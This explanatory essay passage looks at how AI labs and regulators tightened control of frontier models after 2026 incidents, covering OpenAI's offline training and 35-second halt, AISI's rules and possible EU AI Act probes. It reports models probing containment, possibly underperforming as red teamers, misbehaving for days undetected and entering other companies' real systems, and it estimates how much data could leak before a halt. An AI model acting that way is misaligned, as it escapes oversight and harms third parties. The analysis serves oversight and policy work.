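The main change is that frontier training now runs without live internet access. This serves the security sense of control and is also the closest parallel here to confinement in a nuclear plant. Anthropic's models had only been told that they had no internet connection, whereas OpenAI's are meant to actually have none. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company tested this by having its strongest models attack the boundary, and they found several weaknesses. The models might have held something back, as any red team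 of AI models might.

The halt contributes to control in the feedback and aviation senses. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes what control theory would call a faster actuator, a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. An agent that takes one action per second would take up to 35 more actions before it stopped, compared with 600 during the reviewer's ten minutes in the earlier example.

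But the 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop the model, and most of the delay in the 2026 incidents came before that decision. AISI's agents misbehaved for up to three days before the alert, and staff then stopped everything within an hour, so a 35-second halt would have saved less than an hour. In Anthropic's cases it would have saved no time, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. A faster actuator helps only if the sensor is fast too, which is why Anthropic now has monitors that halt a test when a model probes its boundary or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

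Whether 35 seconds is fast enough for the security sense depends on the harm. If a company limits all leakage to 1,000 bytes per second, a model could send out 35,000 bytes before the halt took effect. That is a negligible part of a terabyte of weights, but it could hold more than a thousand 32-byte encryption keys.

OpenAI also designed the system to stop model output if the system itself breaks down. This applies the rule of fail-safe defaults to a whole company's research and settles the always/never dilemma in favour of "never". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier training by reinforcement learning continues, but accepts that these can't yet be as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

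AISI, a government body, has drawn the most general lesson, after bad experience of its own. Its staff must now justify giving a model internet access, which used to be standard in its hacking tests. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected", which is the security sense of control in ordinary language.

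### The European investigations

European officials may have to decide whether any of this broke the law. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) states that the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Since 2 August the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

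Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these tests because it exempts research. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. In Anthropic's incidents, the company meant to test its models in a simulation, as it regularly does before a release, but the models entered other companies' real systems. The exemption probably applies if Anthropic's intentions decide the matter, but if what happened decides it, those companies could fairly argue that the testing took place in real-world conditions.

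If the lawyers are right, the most capable models would be largely outside this law while developers know least about them and often run them without the usual filters. The developer would still have custody of the model, but no authority would oversee it under the Act, which is close to what the IAEA means by "out of regulatory control".

If they are wrong, the Commission will still have to decide whether anyone lost control. Under the EU's Code of Practice, that depends on whether people could reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. This test is closest to the aviation column of the table, which has the least public information. Investigators could ask the companies for the missing details, such as whether anyone on duty overnight could have halted a run and how long that would have taken.
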